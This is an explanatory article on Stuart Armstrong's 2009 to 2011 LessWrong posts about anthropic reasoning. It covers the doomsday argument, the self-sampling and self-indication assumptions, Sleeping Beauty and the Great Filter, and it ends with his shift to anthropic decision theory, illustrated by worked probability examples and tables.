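# Stuart Armstrong's early LessWrong posts on anthropics and decision theory, 2009 to 2011

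## The puzzles Armstrong took up and the forum he wrote for

Anthropic reasoning takes into account that one exists as an observer, and which observer one might be. It bears on how long humanity is likely to last, how large the universe is, and some simple-looking puzzles about coin tosses. Philosophers and physicists have argued about it for decades without agreeing on its basic rule. Between 2009 and 2011 Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, wrote posts about it for the online forum LessWrong. He began by defending one candidate rule, the self-indication assumption. By late 2011 he held that the useful question is which decision to make, and that one can answer it without first settling the probabilities.

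### Armstrong and LessWrong

Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study humanity's long-run prospects and the risks to them. His profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge lists anthropic probability among his past interests and AI safety among his later ones. When readers found slips in the formulas of *Correlated decision making* (2009), Armstrong, a mathematician by training, apologised for the usual sloppiness of mathematicians and explained that they mostly care about getting the idea right.

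LessWrong was new in 2009. The first posts in the archive on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, date from the last days of February that year and are by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial intelligence and human error. The economist Robin Hanson followed on 1 March. Both had written for the blog Overcoming Bias. The heading above Yudkowsky's comments on an open thread (2010) described the site as "a community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*, by PeerInfinity, Unnamed and Wellthisisaninconvenience, shows that much of the early material concerned self-deception and ways of testing whether anyone can learn to reason better. It also records a two-month moratorium, early in 2009, on discussing the singularity, the prospect of runaway growth in machine intelligence.

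Armstrong's earliest post seems to be *Sleeping Beauty gets counterfactually mugged*, which GreaterWrong dates to 26 March 2009. After some months when he could not keep up with the forum, he returned on 23 September with two posts sixteen minutes apart: *Avoiding Doomsday* (2009), his argument for the self-indication assumption, and *Anthropic reasoning and correlated decision making*. *Correlated decision making* followed on 26 September. In October he turned to expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. GreaterWrong lists posts on it for 23 and 28 October, and he closed the subject on 23 November with *In conclusion* (Armstrong 2009). He also wrote about AI in this period. In October 2011 he set out anthropic decision theory in a paper (Armstrong 2011), then presented it to the forum in a series of posts.

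With his September posts, Armstrong joined a debate already under way. GreaterWrong (2009) lists two posts by Yudkowsky on anthropics for 7 and 8 September, and a third, *The Anthropic Trilemma*, for the 27th. Much of the argument took place in the comments, and *Avoiding Doomsday* alone drew 238.

### The doomsday argument

The puzzle in that post's title, the doomsday argument, is older than the forum. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie introduced it, and Richard Gott and Holger Nielsen each arrived at a version independently. It starts from a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all human births. People alive today are among the very first humans if humanity lasts for a very long time and grows to huge numbers, but somewhere in the middle if it dies out fairly soon. Their early birth rank is therefore supposed to be evidence that humanity will die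 out soon.

Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, works through the argument with two hypotheses, that 200 billion humans will ever live and that 200 trillion will. Someone who has considered risks such as asteroids and nuclear war might give the first hypothesis a probability of 5% and the second 95%. Bostrom takes this person's birth rank to be about 60 billion. If the person could equally well have been any of the humans who ever live, the chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis, which is 1,000 times the chance of 1 in 200 trillion on the second.

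Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then multiplies the odds by that ratio. The odds on the small total start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and become 1,000 to 19, a probability of about 98%. A rank of 100 billion, closer to more recent estimates of how many humans have lived, gives the same result, because all ranks within a given total are equally probable and 100 billion falls within both totals.

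Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, notes that the doomsday argument makes a short future for humanity nearly certain unless one initially gave it a probability of about one in a thousand or less. Starting at one in a thousand gives near even odds.

In *Avoiding Doomsday*, Armstrong gave a simpler form of the argument. Two thirds of all humans who will ever live are in the last two thirds, so each of us should think we probably are too. With 100 billion humans born so far, the final total would then be below 300 billion. He described the population as growing roughly exponentially, so the remaining births would not take long. He thought nearly all the popular rebuttals were mistaken and referred readers to Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) for the reasons.

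### Two rules for reasoning from one's existence

The argument depends on treating a person as a random draw from all humans. Bostrom named this the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from the actual observers in their reference class, the set of observers they count themselves among.

SSA is compelling in simple cases. Bostrom describes a dungeon of one hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety of the cells are painted blue on the outside and ten are painted red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of the cell should presumably be 90% confident that it is blue, and if all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win.

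The doomsday argument requires more than this, because we already know roughly what our birth rank is. It also requires that people who know their position should still reason as if they were a random sample. Bostrom defends this with a thought experiment he calls the incubator. A machine creates one person in cell 1 of an otherwise empty world and then tosses a fair coin. On one result it stops, and on the other it fills the remaining 99 cells. Bostrom suggests that before learning their cell number, people in this world should give each result a probability of one half. Someone who then steps out and finds the number 1 on the door has learned something that was certain if the machine made one person but had a 1% chance if it made a hundred, so the probability of a hundred people falls from 1/2 to 1/101. Bostrom compares this to drawing ball number 1 from an urn that holds either one ball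 or a hundred, where the ball is still a random draw after someone has looked at it.

The weak point is the reference class. Bostrom includes all intelligent observers for the purposes of the paper, but concedes that this may be too broad. Olum shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten humans on heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You are one of the humans. If chimpanzees belong to the reference class, you had a 1-in-100 chance of being human on tails, so you should be about 99% sure of heads. If they do not, the probability of heads is one half. Your estimate therefore depends on whether chimpanzees count as observers, even though you already know you are human.

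The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. Armstrong worded it more intuitively, saying that one should think of oneself as drawn from all *possible* observers, each weighted by the probability that they exist. Olum traces the idea to the philosopher Dennis Dieks and the name to Bostrom, who called it an axiom in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. Monton's *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* (2002) cites Dieks's 1992 article on doomsday and the dangers of statistics as the source.

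The reply to doomsday takes two steps. Before considering birth rank, a follower of SIA multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of people in it. In Bostrom's example the odds on the small total drop from 1 to 19 to 1 to 19,000. The birth rank then raises them by a factor of 1,000, and they return to 1 to 19. With N for the total number of people, and before normalising, Olum's calculation comes to:

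P(hypothesis given rank) ∝ (1/N) × N × P(hypothesis) = P(hypothesis)

The two factors cancel whatever the totals are, so the chance of an early end remains what one would estimate from the risks of asteroids and wars.

Whether a person is entitled to the first step depends on whether existing is like being picked at random. Olum imagines a large pool of volunteers and an experimenter who tosses a coin to decide whether to put ten of them or a thousand into numbered rooms. If she picks at random, being picked is strong evidence for the thousand, and finding oneself in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even. If she had promised one volunteer a place in advance, that volunteer learns nothing from being there, and a low room number makes the smaller group about 99% likely. Olum holds that existence resembles the random draw, since the promise singles out one person and most of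 the others in a full set of rooms could not reason in the same way. Leslie and Bostrom did not accept this, but Armstrong did. In 2009 he called SIA essentially the only consistent basic rebuttal of the doomsday argument and gave his own step-by-step argument for SIA.

### Sleeping Beauty and the two-room incubator

The same disagreement appears in a much smaller problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga brought to wide attention in 2000. On Sunday, experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day, and put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin landed heads, the experiment ends there. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

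In the incubator version of Sleeping Beauty, a machine creates one person, in Room 1, if the coin lands heads, and two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Unlike the original, it involves no drug, and Beauty does not exist beforehand. It is a two-cell version of Bostrom's dungeon, and it became the standard test case in Armstrong's 2011 work.

Someone who follows SSA assigns each world a probability of 1/2, then divides it equally among the people in that world. The single person in the heads world gets 1/2, and the two in the tails world get 1/4 each. Someone who follows SIA first multiplies each world's probability by its population, which gives 1/2 for heads and 1 for tails. They then scale these to add up to one, which gives 1/3 and 2/3, and again divide the tails share equally between the rooms.

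| | Heads, Room 1 | Tails, Room 1 | Tails, Room 2 | Heads overall | Heads, after learning "Room 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The calculation for Sleeping Beauty is the same, with awakenings in place of people and days in place of rooms. The last column shows a small version of the doomsday argument. Under SSA, learning that one came early makes the smaller population more probable, while under SIA it only restores the coin's ordinary odds.

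Repeating the experiment does not settle who is right, because the answer depends on whether one counts runs or awakenings. In a thousand runs, the coin lands heads about 500 times, or in half of the runs. The heads runs contain only about 500 of the roughly 1,500 awakenings, or a third.

The SSA figure also depends on there being no one else in the world. If the reference class includes a million other people however the coin lands, the chance of being in one of the rooms is almost exactly twice as high on tails as on heads, and the SSA answer falls very close to 1/3.

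### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA also comes from Bostrom. In his thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates that they consider equally plausible. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers according to the first theory and a trillion trillion trillion according to the second. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary. The second theory has a trillion times as many observers, so SIA makes it a trillion times more likely to be true.

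Running the experiment would hardly change the philosopher's view. Even if it pointed to the smaller universe and erred only once in a million times, the philosopher would still favour the larger universe by about a million to one. Most people find this absurd, yet the same multiplication by the number of observers defeated the doomsday argument. In the doomsday case, exactly one person has any given birth rank on either hypothesis, so the extra observers cancel out. The physicists have no such fact to offset the larger universe's extra observers.

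Rejecting SIA also has strange consequences. Bostrom imagines Adam and Eve, the first two humans, who know that if Eve conceives they will have billions of descendants. Under SSA, being among the first two people is nearly impossible if she conceives and certain if she does not, so an ordinary one-half chance of pregnancy falls to less than one in a billion. In a further variation, Adam firmly resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past the cave, and can then expect the deer to appear. Bostrom argues that SSA does not imply that Adam has magical powers, only that in his peculiar position he would have reason to expect the deer. Olum found that defence strained and thought it easier to reject the reasoning that leads to this conclusion, and the doomsday argument with it.

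### Updateless decision theory

When Armstrong wrote his September posts, forum members were already discussing another approach, updateless decision theory (UDT). Wei Dai, the programmer who proposed it, had suggested a decision-theoretic treatment of anthropic problems on a mailing list as early as 2001. An agent that follows UDT works out which policy would have looked best before any observation and acts on that policy, rather than first updating its probabilities on what it sees and then choosing.

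The difference shows in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov posted on 19 March 2009, according to GreaterWrong, a week before Armstrong combined it with Sleeping Beauty. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying only loses you $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so a follower of UDT pays.

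For Sleeping Beauty, this means choosing a betting policy on Sunday, with the coin at even odds, and counting its total winnings over all the awakenings. Beauty never has to decide whether the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3. In the comments on *Correlated decision making*, Wei Dai asked Armstrong what his method offered that UDT did not. Armstrong replied that if UDT gave the same answers, his method had no advantage, though some people might find it easier to think with.

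## The case for the self-indication assumption, 2009 to 2010

In *Avoiding Doomsday*, Armstrong tried to show that anyone who gives the usual answer to an easy question about coloured doors should also accept SIA. SIA can seem arbitrary when it is simply defined, so he argued for it in small steps. He wrote that the argument had settled the matter for him, though his title put "proof" in quotation marks.

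### From a hundred rooms to people who never exist

The starting case, A, resembles Bostrom's dungeon. Someone creates a hundred people and puts each in a separate room. One door is red on the outside and the other 99 are blue. If you wake up in one of the rooms knowing all this, you should be 99% confident that your door is blue. Armstrong then changes the story five times.

- **B:** An hour after you wake, you hear that a coin toss will decide who dies. Heads kills the person behind the red door, and tails kills everyone behind the blue doors. A few minutes later you hear that the killing is over. You are still alive.
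- **C:** As in B, but the coin toss takes place before anyone exists. The killing still comes later.
- **D:** As in C, but you learn the rules only after the victims are dead.
- **E:** As in C, but the victims die before they wake up.
- **F:** As in C, but nobody creates the victims in the first place.

The estimate stays at 99% in B because the coin was equally likely to kill you whatever the colour of your door. Before the toss, the chance that you are behind a blue door and will survive is 0.99 × 1/2, or 0.495. For the red door it is 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.005. Given that you survived, the probability of blue is therefore 0.495/0.5, or 99%. C only changes the timing of a coin toss that you cannot see. In D you learn the rules later, in E the victims are killed in their sleep, and in F they are never created. Armstrong saw no reason to change the odds at any of these steps.

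In F, however, heads produces a world of 99 people behind blue doors, and tails produces a world of one person behind a red door. Being 99% confident of a blue door now means being 99% confident that a fair coin landed heads, simply because heads produces more people. This is SIA's answer. SSA gives 50%, so its followers need to say at which step in the chain the probability stops being 99%.

Some readers accepted the chain but did not see how it answered the doomsday argument. One reasoned that SIA favours a long future, but that we already know we live early. Another pointed out that the calculation also includes this knowledge, which cancels SIA's shift towards a long future.

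A third reader offered a rebuttal of the doomsday argument that does not rely on SIA. The reader argued that it confuses how long humanity will last in total with how long it has left. The formulas apply to the total, but the starting probabilities people enter are for the time remaining.

### Where readers tried to break the chain

One reader rejected the move from A to B, arguing that the probability of blue should be one half because only one colour of door still has anyone behind it after the killing, and a fair coin decided which. A reader posting as Academician answered with the calculation above. The objector replied that the calculation holds before the killing but not after it, because the dead make no observations, and that 99% would be right only if the experiment were repeated many times.

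Another reader compared the problem to a bag holding one red marble and 99 blue ones. Someone tosses a coin to decide whether to remove the red marble or all the blue ones, then draws from what is left. The chance of drawing blue is one half. In B, though, you are already in your room when the coin lands, so the draw should come before the toss. If someone draws a marble without looking at it, and it then survives the removal, the chance that it is blue is 99 in 100. The reader conceded the point. Drawing first clearly fits B, but it is much less clear that it fits F, where nobody was in a room before the coin landed. The dispute there returns to Olum's question of whether existing is like being picked at random.

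Academician also tried to settle the matter with a bet. Survivors guess the colour of their door and win $1.50 for a correct "red" or $1 for a correct "blue". Anyone who guesses wrong gets a terrible beating. Academician would guess blue, because if everybody guesses red there is an even chance that 99 people are beaten. The objector would guess red, and proposed a different bet in which the survivors vote and a third party receives a single payoff. Academician agreed to vote red in that bet, while holding the same beliefs about the doors. The bets therefore showed how each person counted the winnings and losses, but did not settle who was right about the probability.

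The longest exchange was about the step from C to D. In D, only the survivors hear the rules. One reader argued that you should therefore count yourself among the people who know the rules, and that this lowers the probability to one half. Armstrong added two cases between C and D. In C', the victims hear the rules just before they die. In C'', they learn that they are going to die, then hear the rules, then die. The reader accepted 99% in both cases, because everyone in them eventually learns the same facts, but still insisted on one half in D.

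Armstrong thought the reader's view had an odd consequence. Suppose an executioner cannot remember whether he explained the rules to the people he killed. The view would imply that your confidence about the colour of your own door should be 99% if he did and 50% if he did not, even though they are dead and you never met them.

He then added a trillion extra people who will die however the coin lands, and supposed that only they and the survivors hear the rules. By the reader's method, the coin starts at even odds. You then learn that you are not one of the extras. The chance of that was about 1 in a trillion if one person survived the coin toss and about 99 in a trillion if 99 did, so you end up roughly 99% confident of blue. The extra people have changed the answer even though they have nothing to do with the doors. The reader's rule is SSA with a particular reference class, and bystanders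 affect its answer in the same way that they affect the SSA answer to the two-room incubator.

The reader accepted the calculation but replied that SIA avoids the problem only by treating you as lucky to exist, when nobody can ever find that they don't exist. Armstrong answered that SIA and its denial are both logically coherent, and that they start from different assumptions about the experience of being alive. The chain therefore shows that rejecting SIA has awkward consequences, but by Armstrong's own account someone can still reject it without contradiction.

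*Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard*, a later LessWrong post, tries to close the gap with a similar story. You walk through a wood by one of two roads, one of which may have a trap on it, and come out safely. On the trapped road, you would have seen the trap at ten o'clock, shortly before it killed you. So at ten, both the version of you that lives and the one that would have died are alive and know which road is which, and both should update their beliefs in the ordinary way. If death affected the probabilities, they would depend on how early the doomed version could have spotted the trap.

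Other objectors accepted the reasoning in F but not its extension to possible universes, because F involves a real coin and, as far as anyone knows, no coin toss decided which universe would exist. Armstrong answered with another case, G, in which you learn only that one of two universes came about, each containing some number of copies of you, so you give each a probability of one half. Then you learn how many copies each contains. If you updated differently than in F, you would have to revise your estimate on hearing that a coin toss had decided between the universes, even though you had already given them equal odds. One reader still thought that a known chance and a guess made in ignorance might deserve different treatment, since ten heads in a row should make us suspicious of an unfamiliar coin but not of one we know to be fair. Another reader pointed out that there is no run of tosses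 to learn from in this case.

A related complaint was that SIA needs all possible universes to start out equally likely. Armstrong denied this with an example using two coin tosses. If the first toss is heads, a universe with one observer is created. Tails then heads gives two observers, and tails twice gives four. The starting probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Multiplying them by the number of observers gives 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and dividing by their total gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. SIA therefore works with unequal starting probabilities, but it does not supply them. The critic also argued that there may be no neutral way to choose them. Someone who knows nothing about a candidate's share of the vote might treat every share as equally likely, or every value of the share squared, and these two assumptions contradict each other.

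SilasBarta, another reader, asked what counts as an observer, and suggested that it might be anything whose state comes to carry information about another part of the universe. Conscious beings would then be a tiny fraction of observers. Armstrong called this one of the subtlest debates in the field and said that SIA's results depend on how observers are defined. For simple cases he used "observers who think they are human". He also reworded the post to clarify that SIA makes it more likely that you are in a crowded universe, but doesn't make such universes more common.

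A better answer in the same thread was to count only experiences exactly like one's own. Under SIA, a wider definition gives the same result. If it makes the class of observers in some universe ten times larger, that universe's weight is multiplied by ten, then divided by ten when you account for which member of the class you are. Under SSA, a wider definition can change the result, as Olum's chimpanzee example showed.

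SIA is harder to apply to infinite populations. One reader pointed out that if some possible universe contains infinitely many observers, SIA makes us certain that we are in it. SIA then can't adjust the probabilities any further, and the doomsday argument returns. Armstrong discussed the problem again years later in the comments on his post *Solving the Doomsday argument*. A critic there described universes so large that each contains endless copies of us, including some where every measurement of the temperature of space is wrong by chance. We can't show by counting copies that we are probably not in one of those. Armstrong suggested limiting the count to a finite region, such as by including only the observers one could meet within 20 million light years, but admitted that the infinite case is unsolved in general.

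He also added a note to *Avoiding Doomsday* that another post had superseded it. By October 2011 Armstrong was looking for the correct decision instead of the correct probability.

### Does SIA put the Great Filter ahead of us?

SIA removes one reason to expect humanity to end early, but it may introduce another. We see no sign of alien civilisations, so something seems to stop lifeless matter from developing into life that spreads through space. Robin Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. The filter may lie behind us, for example because life very rarely gets started, but if it lies ahead, our prospects are poor.

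In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) compared possible worlds with the filter in different places. More civilisations reach our stage in worlds where the filter stops them late than in worlds where it stops them early. SIA gives more weight to worlds with more observers like us, so it makes a filter that is still to come more likely. Hanson repeated the argument on Overcoming Bias. Armstrong had told Grace that he could find no flaw in it, but soon withdrew his support in a post on LessWrong.

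He first objected that the argument did not account for time. Suppose a civilisation like ours had appeared by a fluke two thousand years after its galaxy formed. It would see no aliens, but this would not be evidence of a filter, because it would probably be the first to get that far. A civilisation that appeared a trillion years later and still saw nobody would have overwhelming evidence that something had stopped all the others. We know roughly how old our galaxy is, and we are in neither position. Armstrong concluded that we should count only civilisations that reached our level at about the same time as we did. He thought that excluding later civilisations removed much of the argument's force.

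He then ignored time and argued that the result still depends on the starting probabilities. His example has two early-filter worlds, X and Y, and two late-filter worlds, A and B. Y has twice as many civilisations like ours as X, and B has twice as many as A, so SIA doubles the weights of Y and B before rescaling all four to add up to one.

| Starting probabilities of X, Y, A, B | After SIA | Early filter before | Early filter after |
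|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/30, 1/30, 18/30, 9/30 | 1/20, 1/20, 9/20, 9/20 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 1/30, 2/30, 18/30, 9/30 | 1/41, 4/41, 18/41, 18/41 | 1/10 | 5/41 |

SIA changes nothing in the first two rows. In the third, it raises the probability of an early filter from 10% to about 12%, which is good news for humanity.

Grace replied that one could block almost any inference in this way. Suppose one urn has odd and even numbered balls and another has only odd ones. Someone picks an urn, draws an unknown number of balls, and tells you that number 17 came up. That should roughly double the odds in favour of the odd urn, because each draw from it is about twice as likely to produce number 17. But if the only possibilities are two or four draws from the mixed urn and one or two from the odd urn, the mixed urn gets twice as many draws. This makes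 up for its even balls, so number 17 no longer seems to favour either urn. Grace thought Armstrong had done the same by making his early-filter worlds larger. For any given size of world, SIA still favours a late filter. Her argument also didn't need SIA to apply directly to the future. If SIA implies that the filter is not in our past, we can infer in the ordinary way that it is probably still to come.

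Hanson objected that none of Armstrong's four worlds had a filter after our stage. As he read the example, the filter came before life in A and B, and before intelligence in X and Y, so the example could not show the main effect. Armstrong replied that he had left out worlds with a later filter on purpose, because SIA applies only to observers at our level and in our time. He suggested that a repaired argument might first use SIA to show that there are many civilisations at our level now. It would then need to show that there were also many in the past, and since none of those has spread through the galaxy, it would follow that the filter lies ahead.

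He thought the middle step was unproven. Life might take billions of years to get going everywhere and then meet no filter, so that the galaxy is only now filling up with civilisations like ours. Such a universe is improbable, but SIA raises its probability too. Another reader found this objection a little desperate, since civilisations would have to go from rare to common in a cosmically short period that happened to include the present. That criticism seems right, because if there are many civilisations at our level today, there were very probably many a million years ago, and those would have a million-year lead on us.

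Armstrong did not claim to have refuted Grace. He expected a full analysis to show that SIA slightly increases the chance of doom, and he called for someone to work through a range of reasonable starting probabilities.

He developed the point about time more fully in a later post, also called *SIA doomsday*, which builds on an idea of Paul Almond's. In the post's example, a planet has 3 billion people in one century and 3 billion again two centuries later, and its population can change by at most 2 billion per century. Without SIA, the expected population in the middle century is 3 billion. SIA gives larger populations more weight and raises the figure to about 3.28 billion, so people living in that century seem to be at a peak, with a decline to follow.

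But they do not know the later population. If it were 7 billion, the population in between would have to be 5 billion. High populations now tend to go with high populations later, and SIA favours those histories as well. The two effects cancel exactly, and SIA has no bearing on the future once the present population is known. This does not affect Grace's argument, which relies on what SIA implies about other civilisations in the past and present.

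### The dispute since then

The main obstacle for SIA remained Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who is certain that the larger possible universe is the real one before the physicists have run their experiment. *The presumptuous philosopher's presumptuous friend*, a comic dialogue posted on LessWrong in 2009, defended the philosopher. In it, a powerful being called Omega knocks out you and the philosopher, builds a hotel with a million rooms and another with one, and fills them with copies of you both. You insist that you are equally likely to be in either hotel. The philosopher offers you ten dollars if you are in the small one and asks for nothing if you are in the big one. You expect to gain five dollars on average, but you step out of your room to find that you are in the big hotel, surrounded by copies of yourself and the smug philosopher.

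The joke works, but not as an argument against SSA, because both hotels exist and a follower of SSA would also be almost certain of being in the big one. SSA and SIA would give different answers only if Omega had tossed a coin to decide which hotel to build.

Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, defends the presumptuous philosopher more seriously. In the same series of posts, he imagines that God tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a red jacket on heads, or a million people on tails, only one of them in red. If you wake in the dark, SIA makes you almost certain of tails, while SSA leaves the odds even. If the lights are on and you see that your jacket is red, SIA gives even odds, while SSA makes you almost certain of heads. Each rule therefore makes you extremely confident about how a fair coin landed in one of these situations. The dark room corresponds to the presumptuous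 philosopher and the lit one to the doomsday argument. Carlsmith prefers SIA and thinks we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) makes the same comparison by describing a presumptuous philosopher who relies on SSA. This philosopher uses the reasoning of the doomsday argument to tell the physicists to cancel their experiment, because the theory with fewer observers is a trillion times more likely. Each philosopher, if put in the other's scenario, would see no reason to adjust the physicists' odds. Presumption alone is therefore a poor reason for choosing SSA over SIA.

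Matthew Adelstein's *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that every view except SIA has to accept the doomsday argument, along with some stranger conclusions. Suppose humanity will number either 100 or 1,000 people, with equal probability, and you learn that you are among the first 100. This is ten times as likely if there are only 100 people. To end up at even odds, you must have started at ten to one in favour of 1,000, which are the odds SIA gives. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reject both SIA and the doomsday argument, but it should not trouble someone like Leslie, who was willing to take the doomsday argument seriously.

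Armstrong's own later view makes SIA sound much less exotic. In Armstrong (2021), *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, he argued that puzzles about duplicates such as Sleeping Beauty had led people astray. If there are no exact copies of you, SIA only asks how likely each theory made your existence. With p for the starting probability of a theory and q for the chance it gives of your existing, the result is:

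P(theory *i* given that you exist) = pᵢqᵢ / (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …)

Under SIA, a theory on which life arises easily becomes more probable because it makes your existence more likely. Such a theory also predicts many other observers, but the number of other people does not appear in the formula. If their existence has nothing to do with yours, SIA gives no reason to expect more of them.

A reader, dadadarren, pointed out that this treats your existence as the answer to a particular question. An outsider who asks whether you in particular exist, and learns that you do, should update according to SIA, while one who picks a person at random from those who actually exist, and gets you, should update according to SSA. Armstrong agreed that it matters how the outsider found out. *Solving the Doomsday argument* draws a similar distinction. If we ask what proportion of people with our birth rank live in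 a universe where humanity ends soon, the answer is just the ordinary probability, which is one half in his example. If a time traveller instead picks one human at random from all of history and gets you, that is evidence that humanity will end soon. Armstrong held that the doomsday argument usually concerns the first situation and therefore fails.

*Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* applies the same idea to the presumptuous philosopher and attributes the problem to the starting probabilities. Suppose there are a trillion planets, including ours. If life is either on all of them or on just one, with equal probability, finding ourselves alive roughly doubles the expected number of inhabited planets. If each planet independently has a 50% chance of life, our existence adds only half a planet to the expected total. Our existence can also lower the expected number. For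 example, one theory might predict a million inhabited worlds, all rather like ours, while another predicts a hundred billion of every kind but gives our own world a smaller chance of life. Our existence favours the first theory, and the expected number drops from about fifty billion to about ten billion.

Armstrong limits these conclusions to cases without exact copies of oneself. He plans to argue in a sequel that no theory of anthropic probability, including SIA, gives sensible numbers when duplicates are created, and that SIA cannot apply to our universe as it stands. He proposes a modified rule called D-SIA as a replacement.

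## From probabilities to decisions, 2011

In February 2011 Armstrong still trusted SIA. He applied it to a puzzle from Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma*, in which you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If it wins, a machine makes a trillion copies of you, lets them all experience winning, and then merges them back into one person. Winning copies would so outnumber everyone else that the copying seems to let you expect to win.

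### Copies, charities and a change of mind

In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, Armstrong replaced the vague question of what to expect with questions about trading chocolate bars. He found it intuitive that SIA gives the right probabilities, and that a hundred future copies with the same experience matter no more than one. Before the copying, he therefore cared about the average welfare of his copies. Afterwards, each copy would care only about itself, until the merger gave them all an interest in the one survivor.

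Before the draw, he would refuse to give up one bar in exchange for every winning copy getting two, because a one-in-a-million chance of two bars is worth almost nothing. After the copying, but before he hears the result, SIA multiplies the small chance of having won by a trillion. This makes the odds about a million to one that he is a winner, so he would make the trade. His earlier self would pay to stop him, and anyone who noticed the reversal could exploit it to take his chocolate. Armstrong concluded that his intuitions were "wrong, very wrong, terminally wrong". One reader blamed the averaging, which would also justify buying lottery tickets and arranging to die wherever they lost. Another thought the reversal harmless, since people who lose their memories also make trades that their earlier selves would have paid to prevent.

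Other forum members had already suggested a solution. Wei Dai had pointed out that UDT moves the difficulty from probabilities to the utility function, which describes what an agent values. A member called ata went further and argued that only decisions are fundamental. If two theories recommend the same behaviour in every case, we have no grounds for telling them apart.

Yudkowsky had given an example in September 2009. A coin toss decides whether 18 of 20 copies of you wake in green rooms and two in red, or the reverse. The people in green rooms must decide whether to accept a bet that pays $1 to everyone in a green room and takes $3 from everyone in a red one. Before the toss, the bet's expected loss is $20, because it gains $12 in one case and loses $52 in the other. Someone who wakes in a green room and becomes 90% confident that most rooms are green expects the bet to gain $5.60.

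The forum member Psy-Kosh found the same reversal in a problem without any copies. Ten people want to raise money for a charity. If a coin lands heads, one of them becomes a decider, and if it lands tails, nine do. If the deciders all say "yea", the charity gets $100 on heads or $1,000 on tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. Beforehand, "yea" is worth $550 on average, so the group should agree on "nay". A person who learns that they are a decider has ordinary evidence about the coin and should be 90% confident of tails. That makes "yea" look worth $910, so the deciders all abandon the better plan.

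Soon afterwards Armstrong announced that he had returned to his starting point, and that UDT already contained the anthropic theory he wanted. His rule was to consider every possible world, including those in which you do not exist, at its ordinary probability, and to choose the action that gives the best result when everyone who reasons as you do also takes it. The answer depends on what people care about. In one of his examples, someone asks one of two people, chosen at random, to pay for creating a third, whose presence is worth $1 to everybody. If the price is $2, altruists who feel each other's losses should refuse, but selfish people should adopt a policy of paying, because each of the three has only a one-third chance of being the one who pays.

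This also exposed a flaw in his argument from the hundred rooms. He had not considered cases like Psy-Kosh's, in which people who make no decision still care about the result. On 18 February he published *Dead men tell tales: falling out of love with SIA*.

He had also given up on a third rule for anthropic probabilities, Radford Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, which tells people to update on the fact that someone with exactly their experiences exists. Suppose several identical copies of a person are each about to toss a coin twenty times. Before the tosses, their existence gives them no reason to favour a large universe, since one copy would be enough to produce their experience. Afterwards, each has a distinctive record of tosses, which is more likely to occur somewhere if there are many copies. They know in advance that they will favour the large universe whatever they see, so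 the rule is inconsistent over time.

### The bet in the incubator

In *Anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong (2011) takes no position on anthropic probabilities. He asks what Sleeping Beauty should pay for a bet on the coin, and he explained the method to LessWrong readers in posts from 1 to 6 November.

Suppose each Beauty in the incubator, one on heads or two on tails, can pay a price x for a ticket worth £1 if the coin landed heads. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's gains and losses, counts a gain of 1 − x on heads and two losses of x on tails. She breaks even when:

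0.5(1 − x) = 0.5(2x), so x = 1/3

An average utilitarian divides the tails loss between the two Beauties and counts it as x. She breaks even when 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5x, so she pays up to 1/2. The two prices match the probabilities of heads under SIA and SSA, but both calculations use only the coin's own probability of one half. Armstrong's coupon paid out on tails, so his prices match the probabilities of tails instead.

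| What Beauty cares about | Most she pays for £1 on heads | Most she pays for £1 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| A cause outside herself (selfless) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The total welfare of all Beauties | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The average welfare of all Beauties | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only herself (selfish) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Herself, and harm to her rival copy | 1 | 0 |

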